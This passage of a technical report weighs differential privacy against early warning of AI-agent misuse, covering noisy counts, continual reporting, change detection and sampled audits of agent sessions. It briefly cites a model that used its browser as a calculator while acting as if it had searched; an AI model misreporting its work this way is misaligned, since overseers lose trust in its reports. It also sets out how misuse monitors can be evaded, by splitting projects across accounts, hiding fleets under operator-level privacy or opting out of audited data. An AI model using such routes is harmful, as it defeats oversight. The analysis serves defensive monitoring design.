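A program that published the entire database with probability δ would satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy, so δ has to be tiny. The census paper reports a common recommendation that δ be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. For ten million operators, that fraction is 10⁻⁷, so δ = 10⁻⁸ is a tenth of it.

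The usual method comes from 2009 work on publishing search queries, and *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) still describes it as the basic recipe. The provider counts the distinct units in each category, adds Laplace noise, and publishes only the categories whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. A PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, points out that a category whose true count equals the threshold has a 50% chance of being published. To limit the chance of publishing a category with only one unit to 10⁻⁸ at ε = 1, the threshold has to be 1 + ln(5 × 10⁷), or about 18.7.

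Desfontaines and colleagues worked out the best possible method when each unit belongs to one category. They use the same step-by-step argument as the limit on detectors, so that each additional unit raises the category's chance of appearing as fast as the definition allows. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, their formula gives:

| Operators in the new category | Highest possible chance that it appears |
|---|---|
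| 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 | 1 in 7,800 |
| 15 | 1.9% |
| 18 | 38% |
| 19 | 77% |
| 22 | 99% |

Even with the best method, a new technique needs about 19 operators to show up, while a technique on the fixed list needs only about five to set off an alarm most of the time. Multiplying δ by ten lowers the threshold for new techniques by only 2.3 operators. The threshold depends much more on ε. The usual method needs about 178 operators at ε = 0.1 and about seven at ε = 3, while the best method needs about 155 at ε = 0.1.

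If OpenAI had been publishing newly discovered patterns in July with the agent as the privacy unit, the 50 or more agents that joined the main message board in its first hours would have been enough to pass the threshold, provided that some program had grouped their odd folder names together. With the operator as the unit, the pattern would have had a one in 100 million chance of being published, because all the agents belonged to one operator.

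Systems that summarise conversations have the same threshold. *URANIA*, by Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), protects individual chatbot conversations and skips any group of conversations whose size is too small after noise is added.

### Splitting the total into cells

Officials will want more than the national total. They might ask for counts of probing sessions by industry, technique and provider, which quickly produces hundreds of cells. Each cell gets its own noise, which doesn't shrink when the count is smaller.

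If the provider splits the 1,800 probing sessions evenly over 900 cells, each cell averages two sessions, and at ε = 1 the noise varies as much as the count. If an analyst then adds the 900 noisy cells to recover the national total, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 42, which is also the standard deviation of the total if sessions are independent. The provider can avoid this by publishing the total separately, but both releases then draw on the same privacy budget.

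Smaller cells also produce more false alarms. With 200 categories and a 1% false-alarm rate in each, an analyst would face two false alarms a week. Reducing the rate to one in 740, the target of the three-standard-deviation rule, makes every detector less sensitive. At ε = 1, an 83% chance of an alarm in a normally empty category then requires seven operators instead of five.

The problem gets worse if one operator can appear in many cells. Suppose an operator's agents probe systems in ten industries, and the provider publishes a count for each. If the operator may add one session to each count, it can change the table by a total of 10, so the noise in every cell needs a scale of 10/ε. Limiting the operator to one industry would reduce the noise but discard its sessions in the other nine. Cheu and colleagues' system lets analysts cap the number of categories per unit, the amount per category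 and the total, but they must still choose between more noise and lost data.

An analyst who wants to see attacks on hospitals in one region must therefore accept a weaker national warning or a larger ε. This favours a short list of broad categories chosen for their danger, though counts in broad categories fluctuate more, which makes a few attacks hard to see.

### The surge, the thousand agents and the single act

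The choice of unit determines which of the first three cases a private count can show. Suppose ε = 1 and the provider caps each agent and each operator at three sessions. Suppose also that the 1,800 ordinary probing sessions come from 36 operators who each start 50 agents for one session apiece, and that each of the 600 operators in the surge uses one agent for its three sessions.

| | Event as unit | Agent as unit | Operator as unit |
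|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekly count | 1,800 | 1,800 | 108 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Rise needed for an alarm | 900 | 900 | 55 |
| Surge across 600 operators adds | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| One operator with 1,000 agents adds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Single grave act adds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The broad surge sets off the alarm whichever unit the provider protects. Differential privacy suits this case because hundreds of operators change the count, and the noise is only large enough to hide one operator's contribution.

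The operator with a thousand agents sets off the alarm only if the privacy unit is the event or the agent, and then by the same narrow margin as in the exact count. Under either of these units, those thousand sessions would be unmistakable in a category that is normally empty. If the unit is the operator, the chance of an alarm in that category is still at most 2.7% when the false alarm rate is 1%.

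The single grave act stays hidden whichever privacy unit is used. Ordinary fluctuation would hide it in the total of 1,800 even without added noise. The noise therefore matters only in the otherwise empty category, where an exact count would always reveal a correctly labelled break-in.

### Choosing a smaller unit

The simplest way to detect the thousand agents is to protect events or agents instead of operators, but the protection then weakens as an operator does more. If the provider protects each session at ε = 1, an operator with two sessions in the week has a guarantee of ε = 2. An operator with twenty has ε = 20, which is practically worthless because it lets their data change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 485 million.

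NIST, the US standards agency, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a vendor's summary, says the guide recommends protecting everything a person does as the safest default and warns that protecting only individual events can be "surprisingly weak" for people who appear often in the data, such as frequent latte buyers.

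Protecting agents is more attractive than protecting events. If a person uses one agent for everything, protecting that agent protects all of the person's activity, while a fleet of a thousand agents remains visible. This seems to suit the public interest, since one person's questions about an illness need more privacy than a large company's total activity. The Estonian draft assumes roughly this pattern of use, with one registered agent per private individual.

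The weakness is that agents increasingly start other agents. If a person's agent launches 20 helpers to compare treatments for an illness, the person counts as 21 units, and the privacy guarantee weakens accordingly. A provider could count helpers as part of the agent that started them, but then an attacker could run a thousand agents under one parent and have them capped as one unit. The provider would need a way to distinguish the two cases, such as a limit on how many agents count as one unit. With a limit of 50, the person's 21 agents would be one unit and the attacker's thousand would be 20, enough for a near-certain alarm in a normally empty category.

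### Raising ε

A larger ε reduces the noise without changing the unit. With a 1% false alarm rate and ε = 3, the highest possible detection rate in an empty category is 20% for one unit and 96% for two. At ε = 5 and the same false alarm rate, the Laplace mechanism detects a single unit 83% of the time.

The same factor applies to innocent operators. An official who thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular company's agents did something embarrassing could raise that estimate to 17% after a release at ε = 3, and to 60% after one at ε = 5. These are worst cases, and the official would usually learn less. But any ε large enough to reveal a single act most of the time also allows the worst case for everyone else to come close to the same level.

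Even a large ε does little to make the thousand agents detectable in the national count. With a cap of 1,000 and ε = 5, the count must still rise by 1,237 to trigger an alarm, because the noise is added to ordinary fluctuation. Lowering the threshold to the 1,000 sessions that the operator adds would require an ε of about 9.7, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of more than 16,000.

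### Protecting only the innocent

Ordinary differential privacy gives attackers the same protection as everyone else. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) proposes a version that protects everyone except targets, such as terrorists or people with a dangerous infection. The formula is the same, but neighbouring datasets may differ only in the data of one protected person. A release may reveal anything about targets' contacts with each other, but a protected person's contacts can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

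The method starts from a known target and looks for others in a network of contacts:

1. An investigator checks the known target's contacts, then the contacts of any new targets, until this group has no more targets to find.
2. To find a separate group, the algorithm scores everyone not yet checked by closeness to the known targets, for example by the number of shared contacts.
3. It adds Laplace noise to the scores, and the investigator checks people in order of their noisy scores until another target turns up.
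4. The search then continues within that new group, and the output lists only confirmed targets.

The search needs noise only when it moves from one group to another, because within a group it reveals only targets. The total privacy loss from finding k groups is (k − 1) × ε, however many people the investigator checks.

Kearns and colleagues tested the method on two real networks, one linking film actors who had appeared together and the other linking scientists who had written papers together. The targets were simulated groups placed in these networks. In the film network of 235,710 actors, they used noise of scale 20, which gives ε = 0.05 per jump. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found nearly as many as the search without noise, and the factor e^ε for protected people levelled off at about 1.17. The private search fell further behind when the groups were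 more even in size. When all the groups were small, both searches found few targets. The factor stayed below 2 throughout.

For AI agents, the network could connect accounts that share a technical fingerprint or message each other. A provider that had caught one attacker could find connected accounts without revealing much about the innocent accounts that the search passed through.

But the method assumes that an investigator can determine for certain whether someone is a target. Safety classifiers and human reviewers can't, so an innocent operator they mistake for an attacker would lose the protection. Kearns and colleagues also leave open the case in which someone is a target because of the private data itself. That is the usual case with agents, since an operator is dangerous because of what its sessions contain.

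Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the investigations are an intrusion. They point out that a trivial algorithm that investigates everyone and publishes the list of targets satisfies their definition perfectly, with ε = 0. The guarantee covers what the published list reveals, not how many people's sessions an investigator reads to compile it. They also assume that investigations are secret, because otherwise the fact that someone was investigated would reveal something about them.

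The method also gives up the anonymity of the result, since its output is a list of targets and it needs some way to identify accounts. Because it starts from a target that someone has already found, it would help more with the investigation after a warning than with giving the warning.

### Leaving a few counts exact

A provider could instead publish counts without noise for a short list of hazards, such as confirmed break-ins at power companies, hospitals and banks, and protect everything else. If a count is normally zero, publishing it exactly reveals a single grave act as soon as the provider recognises it. These categories should contain few innocent people, so most of the privacy loss would fall on attackers.

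Publishing an exact count of rare events works only if someone confirms each case before counting it. Otherwise the count would include many false flags, which would expose innocent operators' sessions to the same subtraction attacks as any other exact total. Confirming a case requires a person to read the session, which delays the warning.

Attackers can also learn from exact counts. An attacker who breaks into a hospital and then sees a published count of zero knows that the provider hasn't noticed, whereas a noisy count at ε = 1 would reveal very little. A count of one may also expose the victim. And once some categories are exempt from noise, officials can ask to exempt more. Each new exemption removes that category's sessions from the privacy guarantee completely, even if ε stays the same for the other categories.

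The provider could reduce these risks by giving the exact hazard counts only to a small group, such as a security agency and the other providers, and publishing noisy versions for everyone else. Attackers would then learn little from the published numbers. Operators would have to trust the small group to keep them secret, and the public could no longer check whether an alarm based on the exact counts was justified.

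## Privacy limits on continuous reporting

When a provider adds noise to a weekly count to protect every operator at ε = 1, that guarantee covers only that week. An operator whose agents are active all year appears in 52 such counts, and the combined guarantee weakens to ε = 52. Early warning needs daily or even hourly figures, which weaken the guarantee faster.

### How privacy loss adds up

The rule behind this sum is called composition. If one release satisfies differential privacy with ε₁ and another release about the same units satisfies it with ε₂, the two together satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂. Privacy loss grows because averaging repeated releases cancels much of their noise. Suppose a true count stays at 3 and a provider publishes it with fresh noise at ε = 1 every day for a year. Each figure is typically off by about 1.4, but the average of all 365 is off by only about 0.07, so anyone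 can work out that the count is 3.

To limit the privacy loss that accumulates over repeated releases, the provider sets a privacy budget, the total ε allowed for the same units, and divides it among the releases. A yearly budget of ε = 1 leaves 1/365 for each daily count. The Laplace noise then needs a scale of 365, or a standard deviation of 516, which would obscure a count of 36 operators.

Henzinger and Safavi, in *Securing Dynamic Data*, a primer on private statistics about changing data, also give a more favourable rule, known as advanced composition. It applies if the provider accepts a small δ. For k releases at ε₀ each, the total is

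ε = ε₀ × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε₀ × (e^ε₀ − 1).

When ε₀ is small, the first term dominates, so the loss grows with the square root of the number of releases. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the noise on each of the 365 counts needs a scale of 119 instead of 365. Gaussian noise can be smaller still, with a standard deviation of about 97 a day. But for a single release at this δ, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 5.1, against 1.4 for Laplace noise, so it is the smaller of the two only when there are about 13 or more releases.

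Privacy losses don't accumulate when each release covers different units. A session that takes place on Tuesday affects only Tuesday's count. If the provider protects single sessions, it can publish 365 daily counts at ε = 1 each, and every session still has a guarantee of ε = 1 for the whole year. Even hourly counts lose little accuracy. The ordinary week has about 11 probing sessions an hour, and the noise raises the standard deviation of that count from 3.3 to 3.6.

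### Operators who are active every day

Dwork, Naor and colleagues introduced the subject in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2010). They use the example of a website where people check whether they might have H1N1 flu. They assume that each person visits once, so protecting single visits is enough. They add that this assumption would be unreasonable for a search engine, where privacy would have to cover a person's entire history. An agent that does its operator's errands every day is more like the search engine.

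A yearly privacy budget makes weekly counts less sensitive to new operators. With a cap of three sessions per operator and ε = 1 for each week, 19 new operators triggered an alarm. If ε = 1 must cover the whole year, the Laplace noise grows 52-fold and the alarm requires 222 new operators. Gaussian noise lowers this to 112. The surge of 600 operators would still trigger the alarm, but a surge of 100 would not.

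### A running total over eight days

Officials need totals over long and varying periods to detect dangers that build up slowly. A provider could publish a running total every day, and officials could subtract one day's total from another's to get the count for the days between. But a session on the first day is part of every later total, so each new total uses more of that session's privacy budget.

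Dwork and colleagues and, separately, Chan, Shi and Song (2010) found a way round this, called the binary tree method. For eight days it works as follows:

1. The provider plans 15 sums: eight single days, four pairs of days, two blocks of four days, and the whole period.
2. Each session counts towards exactly four of these sums, one of each length. The provider therefore adds Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to every sum, so that the four losses add up to ε.
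3. Each day, the provider builds the running total from the fewest finished sums that cover the days so far.

The table uses invented counts of probing sessions and sample noise at ε = 1.

| Day | Sessions that day | Sums used (days covered) | True running total | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 253 |
| 2 | 262 | 1–2 | 512 | 507 |
| 3 | 247 | 1–2, 3 | 759 | 756 |
| 4 | 259 | 1–4 | 1,018 | 1,024 |
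| 5 | 271 | 1–4, 5 | 1,289 | 1,294 |
| 6 | 240 | 1–4, 5–6 | 1,529 | 1,528 |
| 7 | 266 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 1,795 | 1,798 |
| 8 | 255 | 1–8 | 2,050 | 2,047 |

Each total uses at most three noisy sums. Over a longer period, both the number of sums in a total and the noise on each sum grow only with the logarithm of the number of releases.

Over eight days, the tree method is less accurate than adding noise of scale 1 to each day's count and summing the noisy counts. On day 7, the tree's error has a standard deviation of 9.8, against 3.7 for the simple sum. The tree is more accurate over long series. After 8,191 hourly releases, or about 11 months, its error has a standard deviation of 71, against 128 for the simple sum.

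Dwork and colleagues also wanted their counter to withstand a subpoena or a break-in, so they added noise to what the program stores as well as what it publishes. They hoped this would also protect the collector from pressure to use the data for new purposes. As with PrivCount, this helps little if the provider also keeps the original session records.

### Better noise and its limits

Later methods generalise the tree by releasing noisy combinations of the daily counts and calculating the running totals from them. If A is the matrix of ones and zeros that turns daily counts into running totals, the designer finds two matrices B and C whose product BC is A, applies C to the daily counts, adds noise, and then applies B. This is called matrix factorisation. Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2022) gave an explicit choice of B and C for which each day's figure needs only the counts up to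 that day. Each combination adds the latest day's count, half of the previous day's, three eighths of the one before that, and so on.

The table shows the error on the worst day, as a multiple of the Gaussian noise that a single count would need.

| Method | 8 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on every running total | 2.8 | 19.1 |
| Noise on every daily count | 2.8 | 19.1 |
| Binary tree | 3.5 | 8.5 |
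| Factorisation | 1.7 | 2.9 |

For a year of daily totals, the factorisation therefore cuts the tree's worst error by about two thirds. *Improved Accuracy for Private Continual Cardinality Estimation in Fully Dynamic Streams* (2026) applies the same approach to counting distinct items that come and go, which a count of active operators requires.

No method can make the error grow more slowly than it does with the tree. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) and *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) settled this question, which had been open for 16 years. Without a δ, the largest error in a series of n totals must grow at least as fast as the square of log n. Harrison and Leeman show that the same holds if δ is below 1/n, as experts usually recommend. Publishing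 hourly instead of daily totals for a year therefore multiplies the unavoidable error by about 2.4, ignoring constants. Both proofs hold even if the provider knows the whole year's data in advance, so the limit comes from publishing so many totals, not from having to publish them before later data arrive.

Rare events are harder to report privately. Bairaktari and colleagues cite an earlier bound for series that contain few events. Up to a constant factor, the error must be at least the smaller of the number of events and the logarithm of the number of releases. Hourly reporting makes 8,760 releases a year, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 9. If a hazard occurs only a handful of times a year, no private hourly total can do much better than publishing zero every hour.

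More complicated statistics also have larger errors at the same level of privacy. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021) shows that the error for the largest of many running totals, such as the total for the most frequently attacked industry, must in some cases grow roughly with the cube root of the number of releases.

All these results protect single events. The tree doesn't help protect an operator who adds one session every day, because that operator changes every sum in it. Over eight days, the changes to the 15 sums add up to 32, compared with 8 for the plain daily counts. Dwork and colleagues proved that no reasonably accurate method can protect a person's whole history if that person can repeatedly raise the statistic by a large amount.

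### Alarms instead of counts

If an official only needs to know when a count has become abnormal, the provider can use the sparse vector technique, which doesn't require publishing the count. The provider adds noise to the alarm threshold once and keeps the result secret. Every day it adds fresh noise to the count, and it publishes "no alarm" until the noisy count exceeds the noisy threshold.

The quiet days, when no alarm goes off, together use no more privacy budget than one day. If an operator raises every day's count by at most three, then raising the threshold by three would give at least as many quiet days as there would be without that operator. The noise on the threshold hides a difference of three for all the days at once. Only the day of the alarm uses additional budget. With a cap of three and ε = 1, both the threshold and the daily counts need noise of scale 6, whether the alarm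 runs for a week or a year.

This is by far the best option for protecting operators who are active every day. But any alarm, true or false, uses up the privacy budget, and restarting the system requires another ε = 1. Officials also don't learn how large a rise is, or whether one stopped just short of the threshold.

### A slow rise

The difference matters most when a danger spreads slowly. Suppose ten of the 600 unrelated operators in the first case adopt the new technique each week, and each adds three probing sessions a week from then on, so the weekly count grows by 30 every week. The provider guarantees operator-level privacy with ε = 1 for the whole year, and allows δ = 10⁻⁸ where it uses Gaussian noise.

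| What the provider publishes | Rise needed for an alarm | Week in which the rise reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weekly count, no cap | 900 | 30 |
| Exact weekly count, cap of 3 | 54 | 2 |
| Alarm only, cap of 3 | 65 | 3 |
| Weekly count, cap of 3, Gaussian noise | 335 | 12 |
| Weekly count, cap of 3, Laplace noise | 664 | 23 |

Compared with an exact capped count, privacy delays the warning by one week if the provider publishes only an alarm, and by 10 or 21 weeks if it publishes counts. Even the slowest private version is faster than an exact uncapped count.

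Publishing a rolling seven-day count daily instead of weekly doesn't speed up detection. With Gaussian noise, the count would have to rise by about 880 sessions to trigger the alarm. Averaging seven of these daily figures lowers the required rise to about 335, the same as for the weekly count.

A provider can do better by counting each operator only in the first week of the year that the operator probes anything. Each operator then affects a single release, so the total privacy loss for the year is ε = 1 with a noise scale of 1. If four newcomers appear in an ordinary week, about seven more are needed to trigger the alarm, so the ten additional operators would probably trigger it in the first week. This count misses established attackers who become more active, and the provider has to remember whom it has already counted.

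### Detecting a change sooner

Checking each week's count separately against a threshold wastes information, because several slightly high weeks in a row are more suspicious than any one of them. The standard remedy is a cumulative sum (CUSUM). Each week, the provider divides the probability of the count under a specified rise by its probability under normal conditions, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running score. It resets the score to zero if it becomes negative and raises an alarm if it passes a threshold.

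If γ is the average time between false alarms and I₀ is the average evidence each week adds after the rise begins, the detection delay is roughly ln γ / I₀. Suppose probing rises suddenly by 3%, or 54 sessions a week, and sessions are independent. The three-standard-deviation rule would take about 22 weeks on average to detect the rise. A CUSUM designed for a 3% rise, with false alarms equally rare, would take about eight.

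*Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) makes the alarm private by adding Laplace noise to the threshold once and to the score at every step, much as in the sparse vector technique. The noise has scale 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one protected unit can change the score. The detection delay stays roughly the same when ε is at least 2Δ. For smaller ε, the upper bound on the delay grows by a factor of 2Δ/ε, and Xie and Zhang leave open whether a better method exists.

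Protecting single sessions barely slows detection in the example. One session changes the score by at most ln 1.03, or about 0.03, so any ε above 0.06 gives nearly the same eight weeks. At ε = 0.01, the limit rises to about 49 weeks. One session matters less when the rise is smaller, so privacy slows detection least where it is already slow. Xie and Zhang saw the same pattern in simulations, each repeated 10,000 times. Their method was also considerably faster than the online detector from *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection* (2018). That paper offered the first private algorithms for this problem, and its detector used the sparse vector technique to find the period in which a change had probably occurred.

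Operators are harder to protect than sessions. A score built up over eight weeks can contain eight weeks of one operator's activity, so it needs up to eight times as much noise as a score based on one week. The method also requires the provider to specify in advance what a dangerous rise will look like.

*Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) extends it to many data streams, where an unknown subset changes at the same moment, and tests it on data from a botnet of household devices. This extension would be better suited to detecting a new attack tool that reaches several providers' customers on the same day than one that spreads over months.

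Detection takes much longer if participants add noise to their own data before reporting it. In *Locally private online change point detection* (2021), the delay grows by a factor of 1/ε² for ε up to 1, so at ε = 0.1 it is about 100 times as long.

### Budgets that reset every day

Companies rarely spread a single privacy budget over a year. According to *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (2024), most industrial uses of differential privacy repeatedly collect and aggregate users' data, for example daily. Cheu and colleagues describe Google as tracking the privacy budget spent on each upload, not the total for everything a device sends over time.

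Apple's system is the best-studied example of a daily reset. In 2016, the company announced that its devices would add noise to some usage data before sending it, but it didn't publish its privacy parameters. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out by examining the software and changing its settings to see what happened. Each item that a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2, which is in line with academic practice. But the device could send several items a day:

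| Type of data | ε per item | Items allowed per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The privacy budget renewed daily and any unused part carried over, so the permitted privacy loss over a year was 16 × 365 = 5,840. The actual daily maximum was lower, at 6 on the Mac, where links into apps didn't seem to be in use yet, and 14 on the iPhone software that Tang and colleagues examined. In a test version of the next iPhone system, the permitted daily loss had risen by at least 29.

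These sums are worst cases because they assume that somebody can link reports from the same device. Apple said that it sent no device or user identifiers, but Tang and colleagues left open how much this helps. The figures are also from 2017, so they illustrate what a daily reset permits, not what Apple does today.

Resetting an operator's privacy budget each day protects occasional use of an AI agent but can expose habits. Suppose a provider publishes daily counts by subject and protects each operator at ε = 1 per day. An operator whose agent asks about a rare illness on one day of the year has the full protection of ε = 1, but if the agent asks every day, the yearly total is ε = 365 in the worst case. If nobody else asks about that illness, an observer who adds up 22 daily counts has an 84% chance of detecting the daily questions, with a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the observer also knows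 that only one person in the region has the illness, they can infer that this person's agent is probably the one asking.

The same leak helps the warning system detect persistent attackers. With a daily reset, an operator who runs one attack a day in a normally empty category would show up just as reliably after 22 days. With a yearly budget of ε = 1, the noise would hide that operator all year. But the daily reset also gives up the protection of everyone else who uses an agent every day, and it does not help reveal an attacker who acts once.

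Some designs fall between the two extremes. A provider could count each operator on at most 12 days a year, so that a yearly ε of 1 requires a noise scale of only 12 and new operators still appear in the figures. Bairaktari and colleagues mention work on counters whose guarantee weakens gradually as data ages, which would protect this week's activity better than last year's. Under any design, a daily ε means little to operators unless they know how much it can add up to over an agent's life. Tang and colleagues asked Apple to publish its rate of privacy loss and to let users adjust it.

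## Randomly sampled audits

A provider that publishes noisy counts still has to label every session, and its classifier has to be extremely accurate if the danger is rare. In a sampled audit, the provider instead closely examines a small random sample of sessions. One per cent of the ordinary week is 20,000 sessions. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 83 people working full-time, so a strong language model would have to do most of the reading while people check part of its work.

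### The chance of catching something

Let s be the share of sessions that the auditor samples, and r the auditor's recall, the share of dangerous sessions that the auditor recognises on reading them. The auditor catches any given dangerous session with probability sr and misses it with probability 1 − sr. If there are m dangerous sessions and the auditor's luck with each is independent, the chance of missing them all is (1 − sr)^m, so the chance of catching at least one is

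1 − (1 − sr)^m.

If the auditor samples 1% of sessions and recognises every dangerous one, a single dangerous session has a 1% chance of being found. The chance of finding at least one reaches 50% with 69 dangerous sessions and 95% with 299.

| Dangerous sessions in the week | Sample of 0.1% | Sample of 1% | Sample of 1%, recall 60% | Sample of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.6% | 10% |
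| 69 | 7% | 50% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 299 | 26% | 95% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The 60% recall column is optimistic because mistakes are rarely independent. If the auditor doesn't recognise a new technique, reading more sessions that use it won't help. An auditor who recognises 60% of techniques and reads 1,000 sessions that all use the same one has about a 60% chance of noticing it, not 99.8%.

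Finding one probing session in the sample is a warning only if there are normally none. An ordinary week has 1,800, of which a 1% sample contains about 18. If probing comes in batches of 50, the number in the sample has a standard deviation of about 5.2, so the three-standard-deviation rule triggers an alarm at 34. The surge across many operators raises the average to 36, which triggers the alarm in about 65% of weeks. The operator with a thousand agents raises it to 28, which triggers the alarm in only 18%. A classifier run on every session does better in both cases, despite its errors, because it covers a hundred times as many sessions.

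Sampling is also slow to find persistent attackers. If auditors sample 1% of sessions, an operator who runs one dangerous session a week has a 41% chance of appearing in the sample within a year, and first appears after 100 weeks on average.

### The rule of three

An audit that finds no harmful sessions still puts an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. If a fraction p of sessions are harmful, the chance that n sampled sessions are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n harmless sessions the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators use it to estimate the highest plausible risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

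After a clean sample of 20,000 sessions, the limit is 0.015%, so the week's two million sessions could still include up to 300 dangerous ones. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, the auditor needs 30 million clean sessions, which would take 15 weeks of auditing every session or about 29 years of 1% samples. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes a more general formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the auditor would need 46 million clean sessions.

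All of these numbers hold only if the labeller has perfect recall, meaning it catches every harmful session in the sample. With 60% recall, the auditor needs 50 million sessions instead of 30 million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly tells readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from zero events. A labeller that wrongly flags one harmless session in 2,000 would flag 15,000 of the 30 million, and someone would have to check each flag before calling the sample clean.

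Auditors need far smaller samples to measure common behaviour. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) suggests planning for about 200 transcripts, which is enough to estimate a rate of 10% or less to within five percentage points.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI audited a sample of real conversations for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They first had an unreleased model write the next reply in past conversations and searched the replies for misbehaviour. They predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur more than 2.86 times in 100,000. After the release of GPT-5.4, they searched real traffic in the same way. In a sample of about 700,000, a problem occurring at the predicted limit would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed they would notice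 any new problem that appeared at least ten times.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's detection limit at about one in 200,000 messages. The rule of three would give a limit almost seven times lower, but only if an auditor could recognise a new kind of problem from one example. There is little evidence that this audit would notice one even from ten examples. It would have caught one new misbehaviour before release, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, but that behaviour was fairly common.

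The sample also left out business customers, users of the coding agent Codex, and developers who connect their own software to the model. It included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If a misuse audit also covered only these people, an attacker could avoid it by changing a setting.

### Sampling sessions or accounts

An auditor can sample 1% of accounts and read everything in them instead of sampling 1% of sessions. Both methods require about the same amount of reading, but their results differ greatly when a few accounts do most of the damage. For each of the five cases, the table shows the chance that a sample includes at least one session from that case, assuming one account per operator except in the split project.

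| Case | 1% of sessions | 1% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Surge across 600 operators | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| One operator with 1,000 agents | over 99.9% | 1% |
| Single grave act | 1% | 1% |
| Project split over 40 accounts and 200 sessions | 87% | 33% |
| Agent on its owner's machine | 0% | 0% |

When the auditor samples accounts, m in the formula is the number of dangerous accounts, no matter how many sessions each one runs. Sampling accounts also makes estimates less precise. If 36 operators run 50 probing sessions each, a 1% sample of accounts will contain none of them in 70% of weeks. In the other weeks, the auditor will estimate at least 5,000 probing sessions when there are 1,800. The rule of three also gives a weaker bound. If accounts are either entirely dangerous or entirely harmless, 30 million clean sessions from accounts with 50 sessions each are evidence about only 600,000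 accounts, so the share of dangerous accounts could still be one in 200,000.

Sampling accounts works better than sampling sessions when a project is split up. The session sample will probably include a piece of the project, but the piece will look harmless. Suppose a reviewer would recognise 5% of the pieces on their own, but would recognise the project half the time after seeing one account's five pieces together. Sampling sessions would then expose the project 10% of the time, and sampling accounts would expose it 18% of the time. Researchers found in 2026 that a monitor that combines weak signals from many accounts catches split-up misuse earlier than monitors that judge one transcript at a time, though the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

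### Reading risky sessions more often

The auditor can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by concentrating on sessions that a classifier flags. In the ordinary week, the classifier from the earlier example (95% recall, 0.1% false positives) flags about 3,710 sessions, 1,710 of them correctly. An auditor with time for 20,000 could read all of the flagged sessions and 16,290 of the others. Because the auditor reads only one in 123 of the others, each probing session found among them counts as 123 to keep the estimate unbiased. If the auditor labels every session correctly, the estimate's standard error falls from about 420 sessions to about 105.

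A single serious act that the classifier can recognise has a 95% chance of being read instead of 1%. If the classifier doesn't recognise the technique, the chance drops only from 1% to 0.8%, so the auditor loses little by relying on the classifier. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a bad classifier makes the sampling less efficient but doesn't distort the estimate, because a human still decides what counts as a violation.

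*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system like this that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It chooses posts with probability proportional to their views and a risk score, and a language model labels them at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. For a fixed number of labels, the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5%. Pinterest keeps the actual rates secret, so it's hard to say how rare these violations are.

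Weighting an audit sample too heavily by risk score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the margin of error by 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times wider than the plain score did. With weights this extreme, the auditor almost never reads a low-scoring post, and a violation found in one counts for so much that it distorts the whole estimate.

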